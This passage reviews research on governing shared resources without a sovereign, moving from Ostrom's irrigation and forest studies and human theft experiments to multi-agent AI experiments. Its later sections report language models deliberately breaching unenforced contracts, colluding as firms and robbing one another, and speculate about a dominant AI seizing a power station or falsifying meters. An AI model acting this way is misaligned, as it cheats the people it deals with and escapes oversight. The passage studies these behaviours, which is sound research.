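Stolen water can save a whole season's crop in a dry year. The best evidence of how often farmers stole it comes from Castellón, an irrigation district with similar rules, where surviving books of fines record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. About 42% of the cases involved attempts to get water illegally, and the others involved harm such as flooding a road.

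Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 households each had some 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 in total. The books record about 200 thefts a year, a rate of 0.8%. Guards must have missed some, but even four times as many thefts would make the rate only 3.2%. The estimate may still overstate the farmers' honesty, because on many of those occasions a farmer would have had little use for extra water.

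The rules allowed heavy fines, but the historian Thomas Glick found that the fines actually imposed were a few pennies at most. They varied with the offence and probably with the farmer's ability to pay. Two thirds of the offenders in a given year appeared in the book only once.

### Why small fines were enough

Graduated sanctions are penalties that start low and rise when offences are more serious or repeated. In Japanese villages that the political scientist Margaret McKean studied, mounted "detectives" patrolled the common forests and demanded cash and sake from an occasional offender. The village kept the illegal harvest, and the offender had to pay to get his tools and horses back. The worst offenders faced ostracism or banishment.

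An invented example shows how a small first fine can deter theft. Suppose stolen water is normally worth 5 to a farmer, but 60 in the one year in ten when his crop would otherwise die. A first theft brings a fine of 1, and a second brings expulsion, which he values as a loss of 100. If guards catch every theft and his discount factor is 0.9, saving his first offence for a later emergency is worth about 28 to him. He won't give that up for the 4 he would gain in an ordinary year after paying the fine, but he will for the 59 he would gain in an emergency. After that he won't steal again, because expulsion would lose him more than the water is worth even in an emergency. A fine of 100 for every theft would also deter ordinary stealing, but it would deter him in an emergency too, and his crop would die.

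Ostrom gave a different explanation, based on what the political scientist Margaret Levi calls quasi-voluntary compliance. Most taxpayers pay without direct coercion, but only while they believe that others pay too, and punishing evaders maintains that belief. In the same way, each farmer follows the rules, except in a dire emergency, as long as most of the others do. A fine reassures the others that someone is watching, and a small one does this without antagonising a neighbour who usually behaves well. About a third of Castellón's farmers would have encountered a guard in any given year.

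The users' rules made it easy or rewarding to monitor one another. In Valencia, the farmer next in line waits by the canal for his turn to irrigate, so he can easily see whether the farmer before him takes too long. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The villagers already had to count the cows to work out each family's share of the cheese, and the official who enforced the rule kept half the fines. At Castellón, a third of each fine went to the accuser.

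A user who monitors the others also learns whether they are complying, which he needs to know before deciding whether to comply himself. He therefore has a more immediate reason to help with enforcement than the buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's boycott do.

These orders also survived rule-breaking that would have ended cooperation in many formal models. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka broke the forest rules. They took only what they desperately needed, the inspectors kept quiet, and the commons survived. Villagers were less tolerant when one theft could do great harm. In a severe drought at Shiwa, all the men patrolled the dikes together every night because even the guards were tempted to break the dikes.

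### The eight principles and later evidence

The rules in Ostrom's cases differed too much to explain why all the arrangements lasted, so she looked for shared features and proposed eight design principles. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies relevant to these principles. On a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), the studies averaged 3.73. The nine purely theoretical studies averaged 2.33, and much of the criticism therefore did not come from fieldwork.

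Cox and his co-authors also recorded whether each of 77 cases had succeeded in the long term and which principles it met. They divided three of the principles in two. The table shows how many cases succeeded with and without each principle. The totals differ because most cases lacked information about some principles.

| Principle | Successes where it held | Successes where it did not |
|---|---|---|
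| 1a. Clear limits on who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1b. Clear limits to the resource itself | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2a. Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2b. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. A say for most users in changing the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| 4a. Active monitoring | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4b. Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
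| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Governments that let users organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Small bodies nested within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

For each principle, success was more common when the principle was present than when it was absent. The evidence is strongest for monitors who answer to the users and weakest for nesting, the only principle whose link with success was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

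A link of this kind does not prove that the principle caused the success. A study of 95 community forests in India found that guards were more common where the forest was in worse condition, and the researchers concluded that villagers hired guards because the forest was in poor condition. Success could also lead to guards, since a thriving community can more easily pay for them. Laboratory commons games can separate cause from effect better, because the experimenter decides who can punish. Some fieldworkers also doubt that sanctions are always necessary. In the Nkayi District of Zimbabwe, Frances Cleaver found that people sharing water preferred to spend their time negotiating a consensus.

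### Group size and inequality

Large groups can govern shared resources. *The twin issues of group size and homogeneity* cites the Kuna of Panama, who manage their resources on a large scale and set up a park and botanical sanctuary of 600 square kilometres. It attributes their success to shared norms and a strong authority structure, but agents without a sovereign would lack such an authority.

The evidence on how inequality affects cooperation is mixed. In 18 groups of forest users in Nepal, *The contested role of heterogeneity in collective action* (2001) found that differences among members did not strongly predict how much they worked together. Good rules could overcome these differences when the people who controlled the rules stood to gain from improving them. *Heterogeneity and Common Pool Resources*, a study of 54 forest communities in Himachal Pradesh, India, distinguishes differences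 in wealth, social identity and interest in the forest. Each can affect cooperation, but not linearly.

Upstream farmers on an irrigation canal have a lasting advantage because they can take water before it reaches anyone else. Ostrom and Gardner examined how they bargain with downstream farmers over the canal's upkeep. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the canal yields crops worth 100 if everyone helps maintain it and 40 if only the upstream farmers do. The upstream farmers then gain by sharing the water as long as the downstream farmers' crops are worth less than 60. If a new dam raised the yield without downstream labour to 90, that limit would fall to 10. As with the African caravans that bought ivory, the stronger side shares because it needs the weaker side's work.

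Some irrigation associations in the Philippines reduce the advantage of farming upstream. They divide their land into three or more sections and give every member a plot in each, so everyone farms both near the source and far from it. In a drought they can leave the lowest section dry. Officials receive extra plots at the far end of the canal, which gives them a reason to make sure water gets there.

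None of these studies covers a difference in ability as large as the one between a very capable AI agent and its neighbours. In Ostrom's long-lived cases, no group contained people who differed greatly in wealth, skills or knowledge. Singleton and Taylor (1992), in *Common Property, Collective Action and Community*, reanalysed her cases and argued that users can solve such problems by themselves to the extent that they form a community of "mutually vulnerable actors". If they are right, the design principles describe what such a community can build, and would be of little help to agents that could not hurt one another equally.

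### Users who lived under a state

Ostrom wrote that in these cases no outside authority was present enough to help enforce the rules day to day. *Contracting and the Commons* adds that many of the users she studied had weak, dysfunctional or nonexistent governments. This makes the cases good evidence that users can police one another. But most of these users still lived inside states, which limited the force a farmer could use against a guard or a neighbouring village.

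States could also threaten users' control of a resource. Farmers in Alicante, south of Valencia, built the Tibi Dam in 1594. The crown took it over in 1739 and kept it for a century, and the farmers had to wait another 25 years before they could choose their own officers again. Ostrom observed that a ruler can seize a large structure like this for revenue. A dominant AI agent would have the same incentive to seize a shared power station.

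The seventh principle requires only that governments leave users free to organise. If there were no government, nothing could literally violate it, but a much stronger agent could overrule the users just as a government can. The principle would then have to require that there be no such agent, or that any such agent choose not to interfere.

In Ostrom's study of groundwater near Los Angeles, both a nearly dominant user and the state affected the outcome. California law gave water rights to those who had pumped continuously, so lawyers advised their clients to pump as much as they needed and defend it later. The city of Pasadena pumped as much from the Raymond Basin as the other 30 users combined. From 1914 to 1923 it refilled the basin with floodwater, though others could pump some of it out. By the 1930s it was no longer willing to pay for this on everyone's behalf. It failed to persuade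 the others to cut back, and in 1937 it went to court. The users in this and two neighbouring basins eventually negotiated their water rights, but they did so while litigation was under way. Without a court, Pasadena would have had to keep paying, compete with the others to pump more, or force them to stop.

### Leaving, copying and overpowering

Graduated sanctions depend on users who stay. The farmers Ostrom studied worked the same plots year after year and expected to pass them on to their grandchildren, so they valued a good reputation more than a stolen turn of water. A farmer who could easily move would lose little by stealing water before he left, and he would not fear banishment. The economist Pranab Bardhan studied 48 irrigation communities in south India and found less cooperation where links to cities or markets were stronger. Cox and colleagues suggest that such links can make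 people less dependent on the shared resource. Similarly, an AI agent with data centres in many places would depend little on any one river or power station.

Agents that copy themselves would undermine users' votes, lenient first fines and limits on who may use a resource. If each of an agent's hundred copies counted as a user, the agent would get a hundred shares, a hundred votes and a hundred lenient first fines. Villagers faced a milder form of this problem when families grew. The Japanese villages gave rights to households rather than individuals, and a household could not split in two without the village's permission. Some of the Philippine associations make one person responsible for each share, however many heirs divide it. Valencia ties water to land, so a farm gets no extra water for an extra person. AI agents could likewise tie shares and votes to machines, but the agent with the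 most machines could then control the rules.

Monitoring, sanctions and courts work only if no user can overpower the people who apply them. Medieval Valencian farmers were quick to fight over water, but a man with a small farm could not resist the guards and all his neighbours. Rule-breaking must also be visible. A farmer can see an open irrigation gate, and AI agents might meter a power station even more easily, unless one of them was capable enough to falsify the readings. If that agent could also defeat the others combined, they could not stop it from taking too much power even if they had accurate readings.

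## Laboratory experiments with people

Experimenters can change one rule of a game at a time to see how it affects people's behavior. Ostrom could not do the same in the field, for example by removing a village's fines to see whether its farmers would steal more water. In the experiments, people, usually students, play the game in a room of computers and are paid according to how well they do. In several of these games, the software lets players take each other's goods and does not punish them for it.

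### Trade and theft with no rule against taking

Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010), in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, tested whether property would arise where theft cost the thief nothing. In the game, which Wilson (2015) describes in detail in *Further Towards a Theory of the Emergence of Property*, each of eight players had a house and a field that produced red and blue items. At the end of each 90-second period, players earned money for the items in their houses. A player working alone could make 26 or 30 cents, while two players who specialised and traded could make 80 and 90 cents.

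The instructions explained how to move items around the screen but left players to discover that they could move them into or out of other people's houses. Players could send each other text messages throughout the 67-minute session, and in every seventh period they produced nothing and could only talk. They began in pairs, which merged without warning into groups of four and then eight.

In an earlier version, players could give but not take. When taking was possible, most groups stayed poor. In an interview about his book, *Property Species*, Wilson recalled that every session began in chaos and that only about one in six settled on rules about what belonged to whom. According to Kimbrough and colleagues, property emerged where players organised themselves, understood what they could gain from trade, persuaded the others that everyone would benefit if theft stopped, and showed by their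 conduct that they meant it. They concluded that Hume was right to call property a convention.

Some groups could also pay for private protection, and on average this made things worse. Wilson explained in the interview that when the experimenters let players shun thieves, players closed themselves off from everyone, which stopped both theft and trade. A player who did that could earn at most 30 cents of a possible 90. The models of fortification include the resources spent building a wall but not this lost trade.

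Small changes at the start affected which rule players considered. When Kimbrough put all eight players together from the beginning, every session discussed a rule that nobody proposed in the other versions, under which anything in a field was free to take but houses were off limits. In another variant, players could move between three separate regions. Those most interested in establishing property tended to leave, and theft almost disappeared among them, while those who stayed remained poor.

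An early period of unenforced property can also hinder later trade. In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2008) placed players in three villages that needed a good available only from abroad. Players with a history of unenforced property found it harder to build the personal relationships that long-distance trade required.

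Groups did better in a game where victims could fight back. In Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018), *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*, players had plenty at different times, so each could gain by sharing now and receiving later. Many first tried to take from others, who could resist at a loss to both sides. Over time they shifted to giving and returning gifts, though the instructions had not suggested it. The two games differ in too many ways to show that resistance caused the better outcome, but the result fits the Hawk-Dove model, in which owners keep their goods because fighting over them is damaging.

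### Rules of capture

According to the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, the whalers in David Friedman's example had different ownership rules for different whales. A right whale, which was slow, belonged to whoever had a line attached to it. Sperm whales dived and could drag a boat under, so they belonged to the first ship whose marked harpoon had struck them.

Wilson and his colleagues tested this with groups of six players chasing circles across a screen. A circle was worth 60 cents or a dollar to a single catcher. If two players caught it, each got a quarter of its value, so half was lost. Players could throw a plain line or pay about twice as much for a coloured one that marked the circle as theirs. The first throw had a 75% chance of catching a slow circle and a 25% chance of catching a fast one.

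Groups that agreed on a rule for slow circles chose the one that Ellickson's right whalers had used. But they did not reliably adopt the sperm whalers' rule for fast circles, even though the coloured lines made it possible, so groups can fail to settle on a rule that is both efficient and available. Wilson's explanation is that losing something one already has hurts more than losing something one only expected to get, so other players sympathise more with the first loss and agree more easily on a rule against it. If so, people's emotions help determine which conventions they find, and agents without those emotions might find different ones.

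### What players called stealing

The experimenters avoided moral language in their instructions, but the players used it anyway. Across four experiments of these two kinds, 480 participants typed 175,143 words and used forms of "steal" 397 times, about 50 times the rate in ordinary American English.

People reacted differently to copying. Economist Writing Every Day's *Chat Transcripts from Property Experiments* (2023) describes a related experiment by Joy Buchanan and Bart Wilson on goods that one person can use without depriving another. In a treatment that gave creators no protection, players typed 5,183 words and never used "steal", according to Wilson. At the rate seen in the other games, they would have used it about 12 times. Only one player objected when others resold someone's creation.

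This distinction could matter as much to the agents A and B as who owns the chips. If A copied B's trained model, B would still have the original, so agents with human-like ideas of property might not see a wrong that called for a boycott. But B could lose everything it earned by selling work that only its model could do.

### What talking changes

Talk binds nobody, so selfish players should ignore it when theft pays. Ahn, Balafoutas and colleagues (2016), in *Trust and Communication in a Property Rights Dilemma*, tested this with 580 university students in Austria, Mexico, Mongolia, South Korea and the United States. Groups of five played together for 24 periods. In each period a player divided ten tokens among four uses:

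- Production created new wealth, with each extra token adding less than the one before.
- Each token spent on theft took 10 units of wealth from a chosen victim if it succeeded.
- Each token spent on private protection cut a thief's chance of success against that player by 10 percentage points.
- Each token spent on collective protection cut it by 6 points for all five players, up to a limit of 72 points.

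If everyone only produced, each player would earn 70 units a period. But the later tokens put into production add less than 10 units each, so a selfish player does best to put three tokens into production and seven into theft. When everyone does this, each earns only 39 units.

Some groups could not communicate. Others had an online chat before the first period and in each of five breaks. Some of the groups that could chat could also look up how much each player had gained by producing and by stealing, while the rest could see only the totals. The possible gain in the table is the difference between 39 and 70.

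| Condition | Groups | Groups that put at least 8 tokens in 10 into production | Average share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk | 37 | 0 | 36.6% |
| Talk, with sources of wealth visible | 40 | 25 | 77.2% |
| Talk, with only totals visible | 39 | 18 | 70.5% |

Letting players talk to each other more than halved theft. In Austria, players who could see the sources of wealth spent an average of 0.25 tokens a period on stealing when they could talk, compared with 1.66 when they could not. Even the groups that could not talk stole far less than the seven tokens that theory predicts.

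The same researchers had run the game with a rough substitute for a state. Players could not talk, but a majority could vote to make everyone pay for collective protection. Selfish players would be expected to vote for it and secure 81% of the possible gain. The actual players secured 48%, well below the groups that could talk but had no power to compel anyone.

This success is hard to reconcile with the trading game, where most groups failed even though players could talk the whole time. One likely reason is that the students in the five countries knew from the start that theft was possible and had four minutes to plan before anyone could steal. Players in the trading game discovered theft by stealing or being robbed, and had to make peace afterwards.

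Nearly everyone also had to agree. Ahn and colleagues found that one determined opportunist could push a group into theft and retaliation. In one of Wilson's sessions, three players pleaded with a fourth to stop taking their items and offered to help that player earn more. When they asked for a reason, the fourth replied "just because" and kept taking items. Suppose one person in ten behaves like this whatever the others offer. The chance that a group contains no such person is then 59% for a group of five, 43% for a group of eight, and about 0.5% for a group of fifty.

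### Punishment and revenge

Talk might work because it lets players organise punishment. In one of the circle-chasing sessions, a player boasted about taking circles that others had already struck. The rest agreed to steal only from that player. The plan worked because they continued not to take one another's circles.

The five-country experiment suggests that such threats were not the main reason for its results. Hiding the sources of wealth made thieves much harder to identify, but among groups that could talk, it made no significant difference to theft, production or earnings. Groups that discussed punishing thieves in their first chat did no better than those that did not. Theft was lower in groups where more members agreed on a plan that did not include punishment. But people who already trusted one another may have felt less need to mention punishment, so discussing it did not necessarily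 do harm.

Players in this game punished thieves by stealing from them. This is a problem for agents with no court, because a player who took back stolen wealth would look much like one who had stolen first to anyone who could see only the totals. Hadfield and Weingast's institution for classifying wrongs could have helped the other players identify which theft to ignore.

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared talk and punishment in groups that shared a resource each member could overuse. Some groups could talk, others could pay to fine one another, and others could do both. Fines alone brought little benefit after subtracting what players spent on them. Talk alone helped much more, and groups that had both did best. This result fits what Ostrom saw in Valencia and Japan, where small fines supported an agreement that most people already kept.

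People sometimes punish others who have not cheated. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* discusses a 2008 study by Herrmann and colleagues of groups that could gain by investing together. Students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich tended to learn quickly to invest together. In some other cities, including Muscat, players were more willing to pay to hurt those who had contributed. One proposed explanation is that this behaviour varies with whether people's well-being depends more on their status within their group or on their group's status. An AI agent that cared mainly about being stronger than its rivals might likewise attack a productive neighbour that had done nothing wrong.

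Revenge can also leave punishers worse off. Suppose a punisher gives up 1 to fine a cheat and gains 5 from restored cooperation. If the cheat has an even chance of retaliating and doing 10 in damage, the punisher loses 1 on average. The loss grows with the cheat's power to retaliate, so others have the least reason to punish the agents that most need restraining.

### Unequal players

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the paradox of power, in which the poorer side gains on the richer one. They ran 24 experiments with 279 people, and the results supported the paradox.

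According to the theory, the paradox should fail when conflict is decisive enough. In the earlier example, A started with 140 and B with 60, and both ended with 50 when decisiveness was 1. If decisiveness were 4, A would put about 75 into weapons and B would put in all 60. They would produce only 65, of which A would get 46 and B 19. B would have 29% of the output, slightly less than its 30% share of the original resources, and both would be worse off than when decisiveness was 1.

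In *Competition or Collusion*, Rogers, Smith and Wilson divided players into armed elites and peasants, and varied how easily the elites could reach the peasants. Greater access led to much more violence among the elites, while limited access led them to take markedly more tribute. The peasants thus faced a version of the choice between competing enforcers and a local monopoly.

Experiments give only limited support to the idea that weak players do better by joining forces. In one game without secure property, letting players form groups and pool their resources did not increase cooperation, and there were signs that it made conflict worse. Wilson reports that feelings of "us versus them" led people to waste resources on plunder and defence. A coalition formed to contain a strong agent could have the same problem.

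In these experiments, the software made some players stronger by giving them more resources or better weapons. The stronger players were not also better at planning, lying or understanding the game. A peasant could work out what an elite was likely to do, because both were people with the same screen and the same instructions. No experiment with human players can give one side the combined advantage in planning, lying and understanding that a far more capable AI agent would have.

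### Stakes, horizons and the habits of people who live under law

Players in these games gave up little money by staying honest. In the five-country experiment, a player who put seven tokens into theft while the other four stayed honest would have earned 109 units instead of 70. In the United States, the extra 39 units were worth about 55 cents. Someone who turns down 55 cents to avoid feeling like a thief may still steal something as valuable as a data centre.

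Thieves also could not take what their victims needed to produce more. In the trading game they could empty a field, but its owner kept it and it refilled the next period. In the five-country game they could keep stolen wealth to the end, but the victim still received ten new tokens every period. Neither game therefore tested the kind of permanent victory that made McBride and Skaperdas's students more willing to fight.

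Players in the five-country experiment knew that the game would end after 24 periods. Groups that could talk put about eight tokens into production for the first 20 periods, then less as the end approached. Fully selfish and rational players, each certain that the others were the same, would have stolen from the start. They would all steal in the last period, because nobody could punish them afterwards. No threat of punishment could then deter theft in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Talk could work only because at least one of those assumptions was false. Some players may have disliked breaking promises, or thought that others did. AI agents that were more consistently selfish, and could verify this about one another, might gain much less from talking. But this reasoning would not apply to agents with no fixed last period.

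The players were also never entirely without a sovereign. In Wilson's experiments, the rules barred them from making threats, revealing their names or offering payments outside the game, and the experimenter could expel anyone who did and keep their earnings. The software also prevented anyone else from running a player's field.

Wilson accepts that his players come from a world with secure property and says he and his colleagues do not claim to have recreated the origin of property. They wanted to see how people behave on a frontier where nobody enforces property rights, and why some groups succeed there while others fail. He has also run the trading game informally in other countries, with similar results.

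Still, the societies that players come from seem to affect how they play. Campos-Ortiz, Sutter and colleagues (2012) found that students from countries where trust was higher or people felt safer were less likely to steal at the start. Students from countries with better political institutions were more willing to protect property through compulsory taxes. These comparisons are between whole countries, so many other differences between them could explain the results.

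Fabbri and colleagues (2024) found more direct evidence about the effect of law in Benin, where they asked villagers how much money they would take from an anonymous stranger in another village. People in villages where a reform had introduced formal land rights took about 12% less than people in villages without the reform. The difference came from those whose own land the reform covered and who could reach the courts more easily. Nobody would have taken them to court for taking the money, so their experience of legal property seems to have changed how they behaved where the law did not apply.

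## Experiments with AI agents

Programs that learn by trial and error lack the habits that human subjects bring to the laboratory from a life under law. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Researchers can put several such agents in one simulated world and see whether they come to guard resources or punish one another without being programmed with a concept of property.

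### Agents that learned to guard and punish

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained twelve agents to gather apples on a shared map. Apples grew back faster where more of them remained nearby, and a stripped patch stayed bare until the game restarted. An agent could also fire a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps of the 1,000-step game. The beam took no apples from the victim, and aiming it took time away from gathering.

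At first the agents moved at random and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 games they had become so good at gathering that they stripped the map, and at the worst point they collected less than half as much as when they moved at random. They then learned that the beam was useful when apples were scarce. As they fired it more often, the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level. It recovered without any agreement to hold back, because the beam kept some agents out of the game at any moment, so fewer were gathering.

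When only one of the twelve agents could fire the beam, it drove the others out of one part of the map and kept a healthy stock of apples there, while the others exhausted the apples elsewhere. It had possession, but not property in Hume's sense, because the others stayed away only to avoid the beam. In a comparison of agents that used the beam with agents that did not, each agent did better by using it, whatever the others did. Yet the total harvest was highest when seven of the twelve did not use it. Their situation resembles that of A and B when each spends 25 on weapons to win half of a stock worth 100.

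Inequality grew when walls made an area easier to defend. The first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the walled areas were equally rich, but never did if one area was richer. All the agents had the same abilities, so a head start in learning was enough to create a lasting gap.

Agents can also learn to enforce a rule. In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put eight agents in a world with plenty of berries, one kind of which was poisonous. A berry was worth 4 points, but starting 100 steps after eating a poisonous one, an agent got only 1 point from each berry. The delay made it hard to learn which berry had caused the harm. In some versions, eating the poisonous berry also marked an agent with a colour that only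 the others could see. Punishing a marked agent earned the punisher 15 points and took 35 from the offender, while punishing an unmarked agent took 20 from the punisher.

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), agents learned to punish others for eating a poisonous berry before they learned to avoid it themselves. They did better than agents with no rule against eating it, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. They did better still when a second rule banned a harmless berry, because it gave them more practice in punishing.

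They compare the marking to outlawry in medieval Iceland. But the simulation identified every offender without error and rewarded the agents that punished them. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers had to agree on what counted as a wrong and then give up beneficial trade to punish it. The agents in the berry experiment faced neither problem, so the experiment shows that agents can learn to enforce a rule once someone has arranged for enforcement to be rewarded.

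### Language models sharing a fishery

A language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more of it. Before it plays its first game, it has already been trained on writing about fishing villages, contracts and game theory, and it can negotiate. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a test in which five agents running the same model share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately chooses its catch, then learns what the others took and can talk to them. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 tons, so the agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. In two other versions the agents share a pasture or a river.

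Of the fifteen models tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, but kept the resource going for the full 12 months in only 53.3% of runs. Many smaller models exhausted it in the first month. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. The researchers also added a newcomer after three months and told it to care only about its own profit. The resource's survival rate fell to 33.3% and the average catch roughly halved, though in some runs the other four agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

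One extra sentence in the instructions helped the models last much longer. Piatti and colleagues based it on the moral question "What if everybody does this?" But *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025), which repeated part of the experiment, quotes the sentence, and it tells the agents the exact catch above which the stock will shrink. Weaker models may have needed this arithmetic more than the moral principle. Curvo and colleagues also mixed two models in one group and found that agents running the better one drew the others towards restraint. Those agents had no extra power over the fish, so they influenced the others only by talk and example.

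Newer models usually manage this kind of conservation. In a similar game in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), five of six models, including GPT-5, kept the resource going in every run when all the agents had equal rights. The survival rates are not directly comparable with GovSim's, because this game's payoffs also give each agent a share of the value of whatever the group leaves in the pool.

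### Agents that write their own laws

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) lets agents pass laws, whereas in GovSim they could only talk. Five agents fish as before, but each needs 7 tons a month and must leave the game for good if its catch and savings fall short. Agents can propose a law as a short computer program, preview its effects, and vote on it. A law can limit catches, fine an agent, redistribute savings or exile a member.

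Rehm tested eight models from four companies, running each five times per condition, for a total of 40 runs in every condition. When fish were plentiful, the group lasted the full 12 months without anyone starving in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75% with them. This difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the lake could no longer feed all five agents, the figures were 0% without laws and 2.5% with them.

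The agents often proposed laws that would have saved most of the group, then voted them down. About 17% of proposals would have exiled someone whom the preview named, and only 1.6% of those passed. Letting one agent enact laws alone raised survival to just 15%. Having agents reason at greater length raised it to 27.5%, as did starting them with a shared treasury of 100 tons. The agents that reasoned longer exiled members in all eleven of their successful runs, while those with the treasury passed laws to share it out and kept all five members in ten of their eleven. Like Grafen's animals without territory, agents may be much easier to govern when none of them faces ruin.

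The software carried out every law these agents passed, and none of them could disobey. It therefore acted as their sovereign, and they decided only which laws it carried out. Enforcement is harder to get when agents have to provide it themselves. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let models pay to punish others who took from a joint project without contributing. According to Borah's summary, models designed to reason at length opted out of punishing more often and contributed less themselves, which left them and their groups worse off.

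A selfish agent that thinks carefully will notice that it can leave punishment to others. Longer reasoning helped in Rehm's game, however, because agents give up nothing by voting and the result binds everyone. Better reasoning may therefore make agents better at designing rules but less willing to enforce them when that requires a personal sacrifice.

### Robbery and submission

In *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), nine agents running GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, each began with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and ate 1 unit of food a day. Each day an agent could farm, offer a trade, try to rob another agent or give something away. A victim could fight back or concede. If it conceded, the robber became its permanent superior and could take its goods at will, but was supposed to protect it from everyone else.

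In an experiment by Dai and colleagues, AI agents could farm, trade or rob one another. Averaged over 85 runs, robbery made up 39.1% of actions until all the agents had submitted to a single agent, directly or through a chain of superiors. It then fell to 3.7%, while farming rose from 47.7% to 73.7% and trade from 13.2% to 22.8%. Dai and colleagues compare the change to Hobbes's account of people leaving the state of nature.

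The rules of the game did much to produce this result. An agent that had conceded could change sides only when its superior submitted to another agent and brought all its subordinates along. Groups could merge but not split, so continued concessions would always end in one sovereign. Icelandic farmers, by contrast, could leave a chieftain, and they had no sovereign for three centuries. GPT-3.5's training text also very probably included many accounts of Hobbes's theory, and the agents' instructions were to care about survival, peace and status.

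The sovereign also did not win because it was much stronger than the others. An agent whose strength was two standard deviations above the average would beat an average one only about 60% of the time. Dai and colleagues deliberately kept the differences small so that no single agent would dominate too early. The agents were therefore roughly equal, as Hobbes assumed people are, but even under that condition a ruler emerged only because the software made submission irrevocable.

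Changing the numbers for aggressiveness and greed in the agents' instructions had little effect. But when agents could remember only the latest events, a sovereign took more than 90 days to emerge on average, compared with 21 in a typical run, because an agent that forgets its defeats has no reason to give in. When the researchers restricted the model to its most likely responses, the agents only robbed and resisted.

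### Contracts that nobody enforces

More recent experiments test whether leading models keep their agreements. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), by Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, a customer and a supplier negotiate a contract in ordinary English and then carry it out over 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. Nothing forces either side to pay or deliver. The main version concerns catering, and another concerns AI hosting, which is close to the exchange of machine time between A and B.

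To measure honesty separately from bargaining skill, the researchers tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol on 180 ready-made contracts. They told each model only to get the best result for itself, and gave it a partner that kept its side of the contract until the model broke its own. The models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role.

GPT-5.6 Sol broke contracts at the highest rate, when acting as a customer. It typically withheld the last payment once it had received all the goods, and ended up with about 6% more than an honest customer would have. As suppliers, the three models broke 16% to 42% of contracts, compared with about 3% for a program that tried to comply but sometimes couldn't. The models were no more honest when contracts were easier to fulfil. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning suggests that about 94% of breaches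 by customers were deliberate, but only 56% of those by suppliers.

These agents followed Telser's rule closely. One Claude supplier delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered the price of its ingredients, and then stopped. Any contract with a known end is vulnerable at the final payment, because the customer has nothing to lose by withholding it. The students in the five-country experiment also became less honest near the end.

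The models were better at protecting themselves. When the partner cheated from the start, they cheated in return in at least 89.5% of the games where they could, although Claude Opus 5 sometimes kept delivering for a while and lost money. The threat of quitting was therefore real, and it failed to deter cheating only when there was no further trade to quit.

Telling the models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, cut the breach rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. It also reduced their earnings, which confirms that much of their advantage over an honest player had come from cheating. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tests simpler promises, in games where agents publicly announce what they will do and then play only once. It reports that leading models easily break them for their own benefit.

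Designers can respond by adding an enforcer. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents can negotiate non-binding deals, contracts that a program carries out, or plain-language contracts that a judge applies. The two enforced kinds may work well, but only for agents that cannot overpower the program or the judge.

Language models keep some unenforced agreements, including ones that harm outsiders. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which models acting as competing firms divided markets between them or held back production without an explicit deal. Another team found that only strict enforcement curbed this collusion. The firms interacted repeatedly, so each had later profits to lose, like the enforcers in a price-fixing cartel. The same models might therefore stay in a cartel while it is profitable but cheat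 a customer on the last day of a contract, when no later profits are at stake.

### When one agent has more power

Borah's main experiment gives one agent greater rights than the rest. Four agents running the same model share a pool worth $120, and whatever they leave doubles each round, up to $120. Three of them can take at most $30 each. The fourth moves last, after seeing what the others have taken. In one version it is a "boss" with the same $30 limit, and in another it is a "king" that can take everything left. In a final version, the king also announces the size of the pool to the others and can lie about it. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, with five runs for each entry.

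| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
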